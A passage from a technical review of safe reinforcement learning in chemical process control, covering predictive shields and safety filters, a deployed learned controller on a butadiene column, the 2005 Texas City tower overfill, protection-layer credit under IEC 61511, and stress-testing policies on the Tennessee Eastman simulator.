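A single simulation is only as accurate as its parameters. Suppose fouling has reduced the textbook reactor's heat transfer by 10% and the shield's model does not include this. The shield still approves coolant at 300 K, but the reactor reaches 354.1 K instead of 352.6 K. Full cooling then comes too late, and the reactor passes 355 K about two seconds afterwards.

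A robust shield must verify that the backup controller would succeed across a range of conditions. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends Bastani's method to processes with random disturbances. It combines a robust MPC controller with random sampling of disturbances, so its guarantee of recovery is probabilistic. A robust shield is also more cautious. For example, one that always allows for 10% fouling will reject coolant at 300 K even when the reactor is clean.

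Hilde Gerold and Sergio Lucia address this trade-off for process control in "Safe reinforcement learning via adaptive robust model predictive shielding", published in *Computers & Chemical Engineering* in March 2026. According to TU Dortmund's *New Publication in Computers & Chemical Engineering*, their shield simulates each proposed action forward and replaces it if the simulation shows a future violation. Their shield adds two things to earlier ones.

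One approach is to use a safety parameter that changes with the uncertainty in the process. On the textbook reactor, this parameter might set a wide margin below 355 K while heat transfer is uncertain, and a narrower one once measurements have reduced that uncertainty. The aim is to avoid unnecessary interventions by the backup controller while keeping the safety guarantee.

The backup controller is an approximate version of robust nonlinear MPC. The full version searches for actions that keep the process within its limits for every parameter value it considers, and this search can take too long in a plant. An approximation, often a neural network trained to imitate the full controller, gives an answer almost immediately. The backup can also bring the reactor back towards 350 K, for example, instead of only cooling at full power.

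Approximating the backup controller does not necessarily make the shield ineffective. If the forward simulation runs the approximate controller, any bad action by that controller shows up in the simulation, and the shield can reject the proposed action that would have led to it. The shield would then intervene more often than with an exact backup. However, it can only detect errors that occur under the conditions it simulates.

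TU Dortmund reports that the framework improves both safety and performance, but does not name the test process or give violation counts, intervention rates or computing times. The announcement is good evidence of how the shield works, but without these details it is weak evidence of how much the shield helps.

Adaptation also brings a risk that a fixed margin does not have, because the parameter can respond only to uncertainty that the program has detected. After a month of steady feed, the margin might be narrow when the feed temperature jumps from 350 K to 375 K, as in the PC-Gym test. A minimum margin, sized for the largest sudden disturbance in the hazard study, would reduce this risk.

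*Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* (2025) addresses a related problem, hidden parameters that affect the process but aren't measured directly. Its method estimates how the system currently behaves and adapts the shield to match. The heat transfer coefficient of a fouling reactor is one such parameter. Fouling develops over weeks, so a shield has time to learn its effect, whereas a coolant pump can fail too suddenly for that.

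### Violations during training

A shield can act from the first training step, before a penalty has taught the policy anything. Several studies have counted violations during training with and without a shield, but none of them used a chemical process.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, used a simpler device than a predictive shield. Their "safety layer" looks only one step ahead and has no backup controller. A small neural network predicts how strongly each action changes the limited variable, which gives the linear model

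$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

where $c$ is the limited variable, $g$ the network's output and $a$ the action. With a single limit $C$ in play, the smallest correction that satisfies the model is

$$a^* = a - \lambda\, g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{g^\top a + c - C}{g^\top g}\right)$$

For a reactor, let $a$ be the coolant temperature relative to the value that would hold the reactor steady. The reactor is at 352 K, the limit is 353 K, and each extra kelvin of coolant temperature warms the reactor by 0.2 K by the next step. If the policy proposes $a = 8$, the predicted reactor temperature is 353.6 K. The formula gives $\lambda = 15$ and lowers the action to 5, which brings the prediction down to 353 K.

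Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two in which a ball followed a target inside a box and two in which a spaceship flew between walls. They trained DDPG policies with the layer, with no protection, and with a penalty near the boundaries. After each training episode, they ran an evaluation episode and recorded whether it ended in a violation.

With the safety layer, no episodes ended in violations in any of the ten training runs on each task. When a penalty was used instead, a substantial share of episodes ended in violations at all six penalty-zone widths tested, and the best width differed from task to task without a clear pattern. The layer also sped up learning. In the spaceship tasks, only the policies with the layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting walls and starting again.

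The zero covers only the evaluation episodes, not the training episodes between them. The layer's network had also already learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, which ended whenever the object crossed a boundary. On a plant, engineers would have to train the network on records of safe operation or in a simulator instead.

Looking one step ahead was enough for the ball because the policy sets its velocity directly and can reverse it at once. The spaceship has inertia, so Dalal and colleagues made the safety layer act slightly before the ship reached the wall. They expect the same approach to suit cooling systems. It would be a poor fit for the textbook reactor at 350 K and 0.6 mol/L, because a one-step check with a limit of 355 K would allow coolant at 305 K.

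Oh and colleagues come closer to predictive shielding. They trained a simulated robot car on two tasks, one to reach a goal among pillars and one to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. They compared four methods with five training runs each:

| Method | Violations during training | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with a filter that simulates a fallback policy | None in either task | Equal to or higher than the others |
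| SAC with a filter that uses a learned estimate of safety | Some, but fewer than without a filter | About equal to plain SAC |
| Plain SAC, with episodes that end at a violation | Most on the circle, second most on the goal task | About equal to the filtered policies on the goal task, lower than the simulating filter on the circle |
| Constrained policy optimisation, with a violation budget | Most on the goal task, second most on the circle | Lower with the same amount of training |

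The first two filters used the same learned fallback policy, but one simulated that policy while the other relied on a network's assessment of the state. For a hazard limit, this difference is a good reason to accept the extra computation of simulation.

Like Dalal and colleagues, Oh and colleagues leave an earlier stage out of their figures. They had to train the fallback policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, but their figures cover only the later training of the main policy. The car problem is also easier in one respect, since a stopped car is safe and every simulation has an obvious place to end. A reactor has no equivalent safe stopping point, because after an operator stops the feed, the backup still has to keep cooling until the A left in the tank has reacted.

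### Does filtering cost performance?

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not lower the best return a policy can achieve, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. They call a filter perfect only if it blocks every action that would take the process out of its largest control invariant set, and no others.

A perfect filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so the best safe policy behaves the same with the filter as without it. The filter also replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so every policy run through it behaves like some safe policy. The highest return with the filter therefore equals the highest return of any safe policy. Since the filtered process is itself an ordinary learning problem, algorithms that converge on such problems still converge.

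This comparison is with the best safe policy, so a filter still removes any production a policy could gain by breaking a limit.

Real shields are not perfect in the theorem's sense. A predictive shield also blocks actions that its own backup controller could not recover from, even though another controller could. If the backup is weak, the policy may permanently lose a profitable part of the operating range. Margins for uncertainty have the same effect, so the adaptive parameter in Gerold and Lucia's shield could matter for production.

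The theorem also requires the same filter during training and deployment. This fits the robot results of Yang and colleagues, where a policy trained with only a filter did much worse when the filter was removed.

Filtering sometimes improved learning in experiments by Oh and colleagues. On the circle task, the policy with the simulating filter learned faster and ended with a higher return than plain SAC, probably because high rewards came from driving fast near the wall. Without the filter, cars kept crashing there, and the policy learned little from each attempt. Filtering might similarly help with a reactor that is most productive near its temperature limit, but nobody has shown this in a comparable test.

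The filters above depend on a good model or simulator, which many processes lack. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) instead use an ensemble of neural networks trained to predict the process. Predictions are uncertain where the networks disagree. The filter computes the set of states that the process could reach, and a separate constraint keeps its plans out of uncertain regions to stop the optimisation from exploiting the model's errors.

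On standard safety benchmarks, exploration was substantially safer than with earlier filters based on neural networks, and performance matched that of ordinary model-based learning. But the tests used simplifications of the method, so the rigorous guarantee does not fully apply to them. The ensemble also has little data early in training, so an engineer would need some other protection while collecting the first batch.

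### A separate shield for each group of constraints

A plant has many limits, and a single shield for all of them is hard to design and even harder to audit. *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the limits among several shields. The team, which includes researchers from the research institute of the electricity utility Hydro-Québec, tested this on a simulated power system for a village off the main grid. The system has a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel generators.

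Each shielded controller unit enforces the constraints on one device or group of devices. It contains a simulator of that part of the system and a shield that corrects the commands it receives. The units form a hierarchy:

- The battery unit normally keeps the charge between 10% and 90%.
- Each generator has a unit that enforces, among other rules, a 3-minute warm-up, a 5-minute cool-down and a minimum running time of 30 minutes.
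- A unit above the generators makes them start in a fixed order and share the load equally.
- The top unit matches power to demand at every moment. A shortage is a critical failure.

The policy chooses only whether to start or stop a generator and how much to charge or discharge the battery, and the units determine everything else.

Most of the shields are simple rules, but the top one is predictive. A generator that has just received a stop command may need 8 minutes to cool down and warm up again before it can deliver full power. Before passing on a stop command, the top shield therefore runs two simulations of the next 9 minutes, both using a fallback controller that tries to start generators at every step. In the worst-case simulation, demand rises and wind falls towards their historical extremes at the fastest rates on record, and the battery discharges at its maximum rate, but the equipment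 may use its emergency reserves. In the other, wind and demand stay constant and the reserves are off limits. If a shortage occurs in either simulation, the shield replaces the command with the most similar one that passes both.

At the record demand of 540 kW with no wind, for instance, one generator at its emergency maximum of 440 kW leaves a 100 kW gap for the battery to cover. The shield prevents the second generator from stopping if the battery could run flat before that generator restarts.

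Nekoei and colleagues trained SAC policies with these units in ten runs and tested them on 100 days of real wind and demand data. The policies broke no constraints and used 24% less fuel than rules now in industrial use, with similar battery wear. The shields ensured compliance, but a policy that acted at random behind the same shields performed badly, so the savings came from learning.

They also removed the predictive shield and tried the alternatives from earlier sections. A policy trained with a penalty for shortages still caused some in the tests, while a policy with a learned multiplier avoided them. Both kept generators running as a precaution and used more fuel than the shielded policy. The industrial rules caused no shortages without the predictive shield, so the reason to use a shielded policy on this system is that it saves fuel.

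Alshiekh and colleagues left open whether to penalize a policy for proposals that the shield replaces. In the village system, the penalty made the policy over-cautious, and the policy trained without it did best. Yang and colleagues found the opposite for a robot that later had to work without its filter. It therefore seems sensible to leave out the penalty if the shield will stay on, as it should for a hazard limit.

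The worst case in the simulation is only the worst in one year of recorded data. The test days appear to come from that same year, so they could hardly have exceeded the extremes that the shield assumed, but a harsher winter could. The simulators also matched the devices exactly in these tests. Nekoei and colleagues argue that precise sensors make this realistic for batteries and generators, but it would be less realistic for a reactor with an unmeasured concentration.

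The structure should suit chemical plants. A unit for the cooling system could enforce minimum flows, a unit for the feed could enforce the charging order, and a unit above both could check the heat balance. Engineers could trace each unit to particular rows of the HAZOP table. Recycle streams would complicate the division into units, because units cannot overlap unless one contains the other. If a column returns material to a reactor, a higher unit has to enforce the constraints that involve both, which makes its shield harder to design.

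### Why not simply run MPC?

A predictive shield needs a model of the process, the hazard limits and a safe backup. An engineer who has all three could use them to run MPC instead of a learned policy. This is a serious objection, because MPC would enforce the limits directly and engineers already know how to maintain it.

The usual reply is that a shield needs less computing time. TU Dortmund's project description *Safe Reinforcement Learning under Uncertainty for Hybrid Separation Processes with Recycles* explains that detailed models of complex behaviour such as plant start-up are often too slow to optimise in real time. A shield runs one simulation per proposed action, or one for each scenario, whereas an optimiser may need hundreds to find its next action. The top unit in the village system needed less than 0.05 seconds per step on an ordinary processor, including its simulations.

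This reply has become weaker. In 2026 TU Dortmund also announced a method by Joshua Adamek, Lukas Lüken and Lucia that uses learning to solve robust nonlinear MPC in real time, even with yes-or-no decisions. Gerold and Lucia's own backup is a fast approximation of robust MPC. A plant with that backup could run it all the time, so the learned policy has to increase production enough to justify the added complexity. Comparing the shielded policy with the backup running alone would settle whether it does.

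Shields can also be slow. *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* describes existing predictive shields as often computationally intractable for large nonlinear systems, and replaces their models with a learned linear one. A shield that solves a robust optimisation at every step loses much of its advantage over MPC.

A model with known error bounds can be good enough to enforce a safety limit but too inaccurate to optimise performance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (2019) notes that MPC's performance depends heavily on the accuracy of its model. If an engineer knows heat transfer only to within 10%, a shield can assume the lowest value and still enforce the temperature limit, but an optimiser that uses the same cautious value will run the reactor too cool. A policy that learns from the real process can find more profitable conditions within the range the shield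 allows. This gain shrinks as the model gets worse, because the shield has to widen its margins and leaves the policy a smaller range to work in.

The objection is therefore strongest for a process like the two-variable textbook reactor, where the model is good and easy to optimise. It is weaker for start-ups, for plants with many on-off decisions, and for processes whose economics depend on effects the model leaves out.

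Learning can also be built into the MPC controller. In the first phase of the TU Dortmund project, MPC used a simplified model of a batch column separating ethanol and water, while reinforcement learning adjusted the controller by trial and error on a detailed model that was assumed to be perfect. The second phase, which began in 2025, adds uncertainty and a recycle.

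## Distillation columns: a working deployment and an overfilled tower

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Feed enters partway up a tower that contains trays or packing. A reboiler at the base boils some of the liquid, and the vapour rises to a condenser at the top. The condenser turns the vapour back into liquid, and part of this liquid flows back down the tower as reflux. The lighter components leave at the top and the heavier ones at the base.

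A learned controller has run a distillation column in Japan for more than four years. In Texas in 2005, a column under conventional control overflowed, partly because its level transmitter gave false readings, and the overflow caused an explosion. A safety filter that used the same transmitter would have received the same false readings.

### The limits of a column

The liquid level at the base of the column has an upper and a lower limit. If the level is too high, liquid can damage the trays and eventually fill the tower. If it is too low, the pump at the base loses its flow, and the tubes of any furnace that heats this liquid can overheat. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) cites distillation expert Henry Kister's review of 900 column malfunctions, which found that more problems began at the base than in any other section and that half of those involved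 a high level.

Pressure also has an upper and a lower limit. Too much can rupture the tower, while steam that condenses inside a closed tower can create a vacuum and collapse it. Stokes and Moosemiller point out in *Distillation Improvement Opportunities Part 6* that relief valves usually sit at the top. Fouling or broken trays can therefore push the pressure at the base towards its design limit while the pressure at the top still looks normal.

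Flooding occurs when the flow of vapour or liquid is so high that the liquid can no longer drain down the column. According to Stokes and Moosemiller, operators typically cause it while trying to correct an off-specification product. They add reflux, then add heat to offset the cooling, and repeat both steps until the column becomes unstable. Stokes and Moosemiller consider flooding a safety problem mainly when it raises the pressure too far.

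Temperature limits also protect against overpressure, because hotter liquid boils faster. The start-up procedure for the Texas column capped the temperature of the liquid returning from the reboiler at 135°C and limited its rise to about 28°C an hour.

### Why a column is harder to filter than a reactor

The limit on the liquid level at the base is the easiest of these to write as a barrier function, since the outlet valve acts directly on the level. Measuring the level is difficult because many instruments depend on the density of the liquid, which changes with temperature and composition.

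The variables under the other limits respond slowly, because a change in reflux at the top has to pass from tray to tray before it reaches the base. Each tray adds another condition to those a barrier filter needs, as the cooling jacket did on the reactor. A predictive shield does not need these conditions, but it has to simulate far enough ahead for the effect to arrive, and it needs a starting composition for every tray. Plants measure few of these compositions, so engineers often infer them from tray temperatures, which also change with pressure.

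A column also has far too many variables for an exact safe set. Column A, a standard simulated column with 40 stages, has 82 state variables, and other columns may have hundreds, according to the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* by Bloor and colleagues.

A column's controls also interfere with each other. On Column A, an adjustment that changes the purity of one product has only about one thirty-sixth of its normal effect when another controller holds the other product's purity constant. A filter can therefore be badly wrong about the effect of its correction if its prediction leaves out the other controllers. Near flooding, the response can even reverse, so that extra reflux makes the product less pure, which a model fitted to normal operation would not predict.

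### A learned controller at a butadiene plant

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at its plant in Yokkaichi. On one purification column, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials said in a joint statement (Yokogawa, 2023) that the plant's existing PID and advanced control could not handle this task.

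Yokogawa's reinforcement learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, controlled the column for 35 consecutive days in January and February 2022. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and in March 2023 the companies announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt the controller. In a 2026 conference talk, Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the controller had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. Control Global reported the talk in *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored.

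The companies report the following results:

- During the first 35 days, no operator had to take over and the column made no off-specification product.
- Steam use was about 40% lower than under manual control.
- The column stayed stable while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C over the year and the feed composition changed daily.
- The same model still worked after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown.

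The last two results are rare evidence from a real plant about distribution shift, but they cover ordinary variation, not equipment failures. The steam saving is measured against operators, so it does not show how the policy would compare with a well-tuned MPC controller.

Sakura said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The policy learned on a simulator that the team had built from plant data, so its exploration could not upset the column. Engineers then reviewed its actions for safety and energy savings, and retrained it when they could not explain its behaviour. For the next six months, operators checked its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. After that, the policy controlled the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch back to conventional control at any time.

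Operator takeover is a more credible safeguard on this column than on the textbook reactor, which can exceed its limit in seconds. Operators had controlled the column's level with one adjustment every 15 minutes.

It is less clear what the rule-based limits cover. If they only restrict valve positions, they do not guarantee a safe liquid level, because the tower will eventually fill if its outlet valve stays slightly too far closed. In Yokogawa's statement, Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology attributes the reliability of such controllers to process knowledge built into the reward. This suggests that the policy learned to keep the level safe at least partly through its reward, as in the penalty methods.

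Neither account reports the column's hazard limits, the number of violations, alarms or trips, or how often the rule-based limits overrode the policy. Yokogawa states that "no problems were observed", but it might not have counted a brief excursion past a level limit as a problem. The deployment is therefore good evidence that a learned policy can run a column for years inside conventional safeguards, but weak evidence about how well the policy itself respects hazard limits.

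### A predictive gate on a simulated column

Simulated column studies that count violations seem to be rare. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) is one recent example, though its supervisor is a language model rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Every five minutes, the language model proposes target purities for Column A's two products, and an MPC controller implements them.

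A gate checks each proposal first. It copies the current state of the simulated column, runs the copy 30 minutes ahead and tests nine constraints, which cover product purity, the liquid held at the top and base, and feasible flows and valve positions. If the copy breaks any of them, the gate keeps the last target it accepted.

The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them because the target purity of 99% was exactly at the upper purity limit. MPC settled above the target by at most a few hundredths of a percentage point, and the gate counted this as a violation. At one operating point with a low feed rate, the gate rejected the normal target in the first cycle and had no earlier target to fall back on, so all 50 runs ended there. These are purity limits rather than hazard limits, but the same would happen to a reactor with its temperature setpoint at its temperature limit.

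The gate also missed a slow drift at first. When the feed rose by 20% at one operating point, the language model without the gate went wrong in six of ten runs because it adopted the drifting purity as its new target. With the gate in place, the early proposals still passed because each one was safe for the next 30 minutes, although the sequence was dangerous. The gate eventually blocked 23 of 120 proposals, which cut the 95th percentile of accumulated purity error from 11.5 to 0.77.

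However, it could not return the column to specification. It fell back on the last accepted target, which had also drifted, and in one documented run it rejected the language model's attempt to do so because the simulation produced a negative flow. Bastani's shield, by contrast, approves an action only if a backup controller can then reach a region known to be safe. Rosenthal found that a one-line change to the language model's instructions removed the drift in all ten runs.

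The gate had an exact copy of the simulated column, so these tests leave out model and sensor errors. Rosenthal acknowledges that the gate's 100% detection rate follows from how the study defines a violation. None of the nine constraints covers flooding or pressure.

### The Texas City tower

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a 52-metre column after maintenance. No learned controller was involved. The operators pumped in about 130 m³ of feed an hour for three hours with the outlet valve at the base closed. The board operator, who ran the unit from the control room, believed the instructions were to keep the heavy product out of storage.

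The level transmitter covered only 1.5 metres of the tower, from about 1.2 to 2.7 metres above the base. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later worked out the actual levels:

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level | Apparent margin below 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:51 | 97% | 2.7 m | about 4 m | 0.05 m |
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m | 0.11 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m | 0.18 m |
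| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m | 0.30 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m | 0.34 m |

The reading fell because of how the instrument worked. It weighed a metal body hanging in the liquid, which seems lighter as more of it is submerged. Once the liquid covered the body completely, a higher level made no difference and only the density mattered. Tests after the accident showed that the submerged instrument read 100% at a specific gravity of 0.705, so in general

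$$\text{reading} \approx \frac{\text{specific gravity}}{0.705} \times 100\%$$

At about 150°C, the liquid at the base had a specific gravity of about 0.55, which gives a level reading of 78%, the last in the table. The board operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the falling reading looked normal.

The other level instruments gave no useful warning. An alarm at 72% had been on since the night before, but operators routinely filled the tower past that point during start-up. A separate alarm at 78% failed to sound. The sight glass, which should have shown the level directly, had been too dirty to read for years. The tower had no automatic shutdown for high level.

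At 13:14, liquid spilled over the top of the tower and the relief valves opened. About 196,000 litres flowed towards a drum and stack that vented to the open air. The vapour exploded six minutes later, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The refinery had carried out HAZOP studies of this unit in 1993, 1998 and 2003. None identified that overfilling the tower could send liquid through the relief valves and into the drum. A separate safety review treated overfilling as not credible, partly because the tower had the level transmitter and its alarm. A filter based on these studies might have had no level limit.

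### What a filter would have done

A filter on the tower that used only the level reading, with its limit at 100% of the transmitter's range, would never have intervened. The reading was below 100% and falling as the tower filled, so the apparent margin grew.

A lower limit would have worked better. With a limit of 72%, the filter would have blocked the feed all morning, because the reading never fell below 78%. At 80%, it would have blocked the feed only until the liquid became hot enough to bring the reading below the limit. But operators usually ran start-ups well above 72%, so they would probably have asked for a higher limit or switched the filter off.

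An ordinary level controller might have prevented the accident despite the faulty transmitter. The start-up procedure called for automatic control of the level at 50%. The transmitter read between 78% and 97%, so the controller would have opened the outlet valve.

A barrier filter would also use the measured flows. If $F$ is the feed flow, $B$ the outlet flow, $A$ the cross-section of the tower and $L$ the measured level, the filter requires

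$$F \le B + \alpha A\,(L_{max} - L)$$

The recorded levels imply a cross-section of about 11.5 m². The outlet flow meter was also wrong, showing about 27 m³ an hour while the valve was closed. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 per minute and the limit at 100%, the filter would have cut the feed from about 130 to 30 m³ an hour at 9:51. As the reading fell to 78%, the filter would have let the feed rise to 50 m³ an hour.

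If the reading had fallen as it did that day, the level would have been about 16 metres at 13:14, ignoring the liquid's expansion as it warmed. The level would have kept rising by more than 4 metres an hour, and the tower would have overflowed about eight hours later. The filter cannot stop this rise because the false margin never shrinks, however much liquid enters. Even with a correct outlet flow meter, the level would have kept rising, though more slowly.

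Checking whether the instruments agreed would have worked much sooner. According to the flow meters, including the faulty one, the tower was gaining 105 m³ an hour. At that rate, the level should have risen 1.5 metres, the transmitter's entire range, in ten minutes. The level reading did not rise at all, so a program that compared it with the flows could have stopped the feed before 10:05. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board criticised the control room display for showing the flows in and out on separate screens and not calculating the balance.

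Comparing readings from pressure transmitters at the base and top of the tower would also have shown the overfilling by 11:16. Twenty metres of this liquid adds roughly 130 kPa of pressure at the base, while 2.7 metres adds about 17 kPa.

### How much credit a filter can claim

Safety engineers use layer of protection analysis to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards. They estimate how often an initiating event occurs and multiply this frequency by the probability that each layer fails when needed:

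$$f_{harm} = f_{event} \times P_1 \times P_2 \times \dots$$

A layer that fails one time in ten has a risk reduction factor of 10. Multiplying the factors of several layers is valid only if the layers fail independently of each other and of the initiating event.

IEC 61511, an international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, limits how much risk reduction engineers can credit to the basic process control system, the ordinary system that runs the plant. The 2003 edition (IEC, 2003) requires the risk reduction factor to be below 10 unless engineers design the control system to the full safety standard. Ed Marszal, a member of the related standards committee, explains in a podcast by the consultancy Kenexis that the current edition allows exactly 10.

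The current edition also lets engineers claim at most two protection layers in the same control system for one accident scenario, or only one if a control loop failure in that system starts the scenario. The layers must be separate enough to achieve the claimed risk reduction. Marszal's rule of thumb is that they may share a processor, but need their own sensors, input and output cards, and valves. A standby processor does not make the control system redundant, because it takes over only if the system detects the first processor's failure.

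A table of protection layers from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) applies the same principle. Engineers can credit the control system as a protection layer only if it has no part in the initiating event.

For a filter that runs beside a learned policy and protects the level in a column, these rules lead to the following limits:

| Filter hardware | What starts the scenario | Largest risk reduction factor |
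|---|---|---|
| Same transmitter and valve as the policy | The policy's control loop fails | 1, which means no credit |
| Own transmitter, cards and valve | The policy's control loop fails | 10 |
| Either arrangement | Equipment outside the control system fails, such as a pump | 10, and another 10 for one more separate layer, such as an operator alarm |

Most filters in the published studies belong in the first row, because they use the same state measurements as the policy and correct the same action. Such a filter still protects against a bad decision by the policy when the transmitter works, but hazard teams usually treat a control loop failure as one event, whether the sensor, the program or the valve caused it. Engineers would need a detailed analysis of each cause to claim more for the filter.

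Sharing a sensor can remove most of the benefit of a second layer. Suppose two layers each fail one time in ten. If they are fully independent, both fail one time in 100, so together they reduce risk by a factor of 100. If a shared transmitter causes most of the failures and fails 8% of the time, both layers fail together at least 8% of the time, and the factor drops to about 12. If they share only a processor that fails one time in 1,000, the factor is about 93. Adding a third layer on that processor would raise it to only about 500, compared with 1,000 for three independent layers, which is why the standard stops at two.

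Learned controllers add another shared component, the process model. If engineers train the policy on a simulator and build the filter from it too, one wrong parameter can lead the policy to propose a dangerous action and the filter to approve it, even with separate transmitters. Engineers also have to test and document any layer they credit, and review changes to it, so a filter that keeps learning would be hard to credit.

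Under the IEC standard, engineers also cannot assume a dangerous failure rate below $10^{-5}$ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years, for an ordinary control system. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence from operating experience alone, a learned controller would have to run for about 34 years without a dangerous failure, and the one at ENEOS Materials has run for a little over four.

### Fewer demands on the trip system

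A filter that is given no credit can still make a plant safer, because it reduces how often the process reaches its trip limit. Suppose that over ten years, a column's level would reach the trip point four times because of bad decisions by the policy and once because of a faulty transmitter. If the trip system, which has its own sensor, fails one time in 100, the column would overfill about once in 200 years.

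If a filter on the shared transmitter stopped nine out of ten bad decisions, the trip system would receive 1.4 demands in ten years instead of 5, and the tower would overfill about once in 700 years. This filter would not prevent the demand caused by the faulty transmitter, but a filter with its own transmitter could make that demand less likely too.

This benefit also matters for the design of the trip system. IEC requires the system's specification to state the expected sources of demand and how often they occur. If a new policy reaches the trip point more often than the old controller did, the plant no longer matches that specification, even if every trip works.

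Conventional plants already use similar protection. Marszal's example in the Kenexis podcast is a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst, so the trip system cuts off the fuel. Restarting is slow because operators must clear the furnace of gas and relight it. Many plants therefore program the control system to turn the flame down to a minimum first, and delay the trip if the tubes can withstand the heat for long enough. If the flow returns in time, the furnace doesn't have to shut down.

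According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the Instrument Society of America suggested a high-level override for columns in 1985. The override gradually reduces the feed as the level rises and eventually stops it, much as a barrier filter would. Where overfilling could have severe consequences, the Board recommends separate instruments and a highly reliable safety instrumented system. This recommendation still applies when a learned policy controls the column. The policy's filter can serve as the override, preferably with a second level measurement, while the trip system remains separate from the policy and the filter.

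Engineers should count how often the filter intervenes. Frequent interventions show that the policy keeps choosing actions that move the process towards the limit, and that the trip system would face many more demands if the filter failed. ENEOS Materials could provide useful evidence by publishing this count for its rule-based limits.

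## Testing trained controllers under shifted disturbances: the Tennessee Eastman process

Finding out how a policy copes with unusual conditions can take years on a real column. Engineers can find out sooner on a simulated plant, using disturbances that were absent or milder in training. The standard simulator for a whole plant is the Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel based on an industrial process in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (1993).

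### The simulated plant

Four reactants, A, C, D and E, enter a cooled reactor. Two main reactions turn them into the liquid products G and H, and two side reactions make a byproduct. All four reactions give off heat. A condenser and a separator remove the liquid from the reactor's outlet stream, a compressor returns the unreacted gas to the reactor, and a stripper removes leftover reactants from the product. Because the gas is recycled, a disturbance in one unit spreads to the others. The plant is unstable without control, according to *Advantages of OKID-ERA Identification in Control Systems* (2022).

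The controller can adjust 12 variables and receives 41 measurements, of which 22 are continuous and 19 arrive only every 6 or 15 minutes. The reactor feed analysis also has a 6-minute delay (*Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, 2026), so the controller may be using a composition that is 12 minutes old. Many fault-detection studies report 52 variables. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) explains that these are the 41 measurements and 11 of the 12 manipulated variables.

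The plant's hazard limits stop the simulation if the reactor exceeds 3,000 kPa (gauge) or 175°C, or if the liquid volume in the reactor, separator or stripper goes out of bounds, according to *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026). The pressure limit matters most for a policy that learns to save money. *Self-optimizing control of a large-scale plant* (Larsson, Hestetun and colleagues, 2001) found that the plant is cheapest to run at the highest reactor pressure its operating constraints allow.

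The original benchmark has 20 standard disturbances, and the later fault-detection data have 21. The disturbances differ greatly in difficulty. Disturbance 4 warms the reactor's cooling water, which is easily corrected by increasing the water's flow. Disturbance 6 cuts off feed A, which Larsson and colleagues considered so serious that they left it for override controls to handle.

### Five points outside the training range

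A small change in a disturbance can have a large effect on a learned controller. In *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023) trained a policy to adjust the valve for feed A while the plant lost 65% of that feed. They then tested it with a loss of 70%, close to the point where the plant shuts down. The table gives the average total setpoint error over ten runs.

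| Controller | 65% loss (as in training) | 70% loss |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 17.71 | 23.54 |
| Learned policy | 2.58 | 12.25 |
| Learned policy plus PID | 1.85 | 6.25 |

At 70%, the policy's error was still about half that of PID, but it had grown almost fivefold, while PID's had grown by a third. The policy also failed to bring the flow back to normal.

The third controller adds the outputs of the policy and the PID controller. At 65%, the PID contribution faded to zero once the policy had taken over. At 70%, it returned and corrected part of the policy's remaining error. This is a simple form of protection against distribution shift, but it does not include a hazard limit, and the figures measure setpoint error rather than violations.

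### DEPLOY-RL: searching for the failure boundary

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) propose a test that engineers would run on a trained policy before deployment. The test returns a decision to deploy the policy, reject it, or abstain and leave the plant to a conventional controller.

The test needs a description of the conditions that the policy will face in use, which Jang and colleagues call the deployment contract. Theirs consists of 70% normal conditions and 30% stress conditions. On the Tennessee Eastman process, the stresses are the 21 disturbances, measurement noise and sticking valves. Each simulated run lasts 48 hours and receives a score:

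$$f = 1 - \left(0.5\,v + 0.3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05} + 0.2\,\frac{t_{rec}}{H}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the violation rate, $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}$ measures the worst 5% of outcomes, $t_{rec}$ is the recovery time and $H$ is the run length. A run counts as a failure if $f$ is below 0.8.

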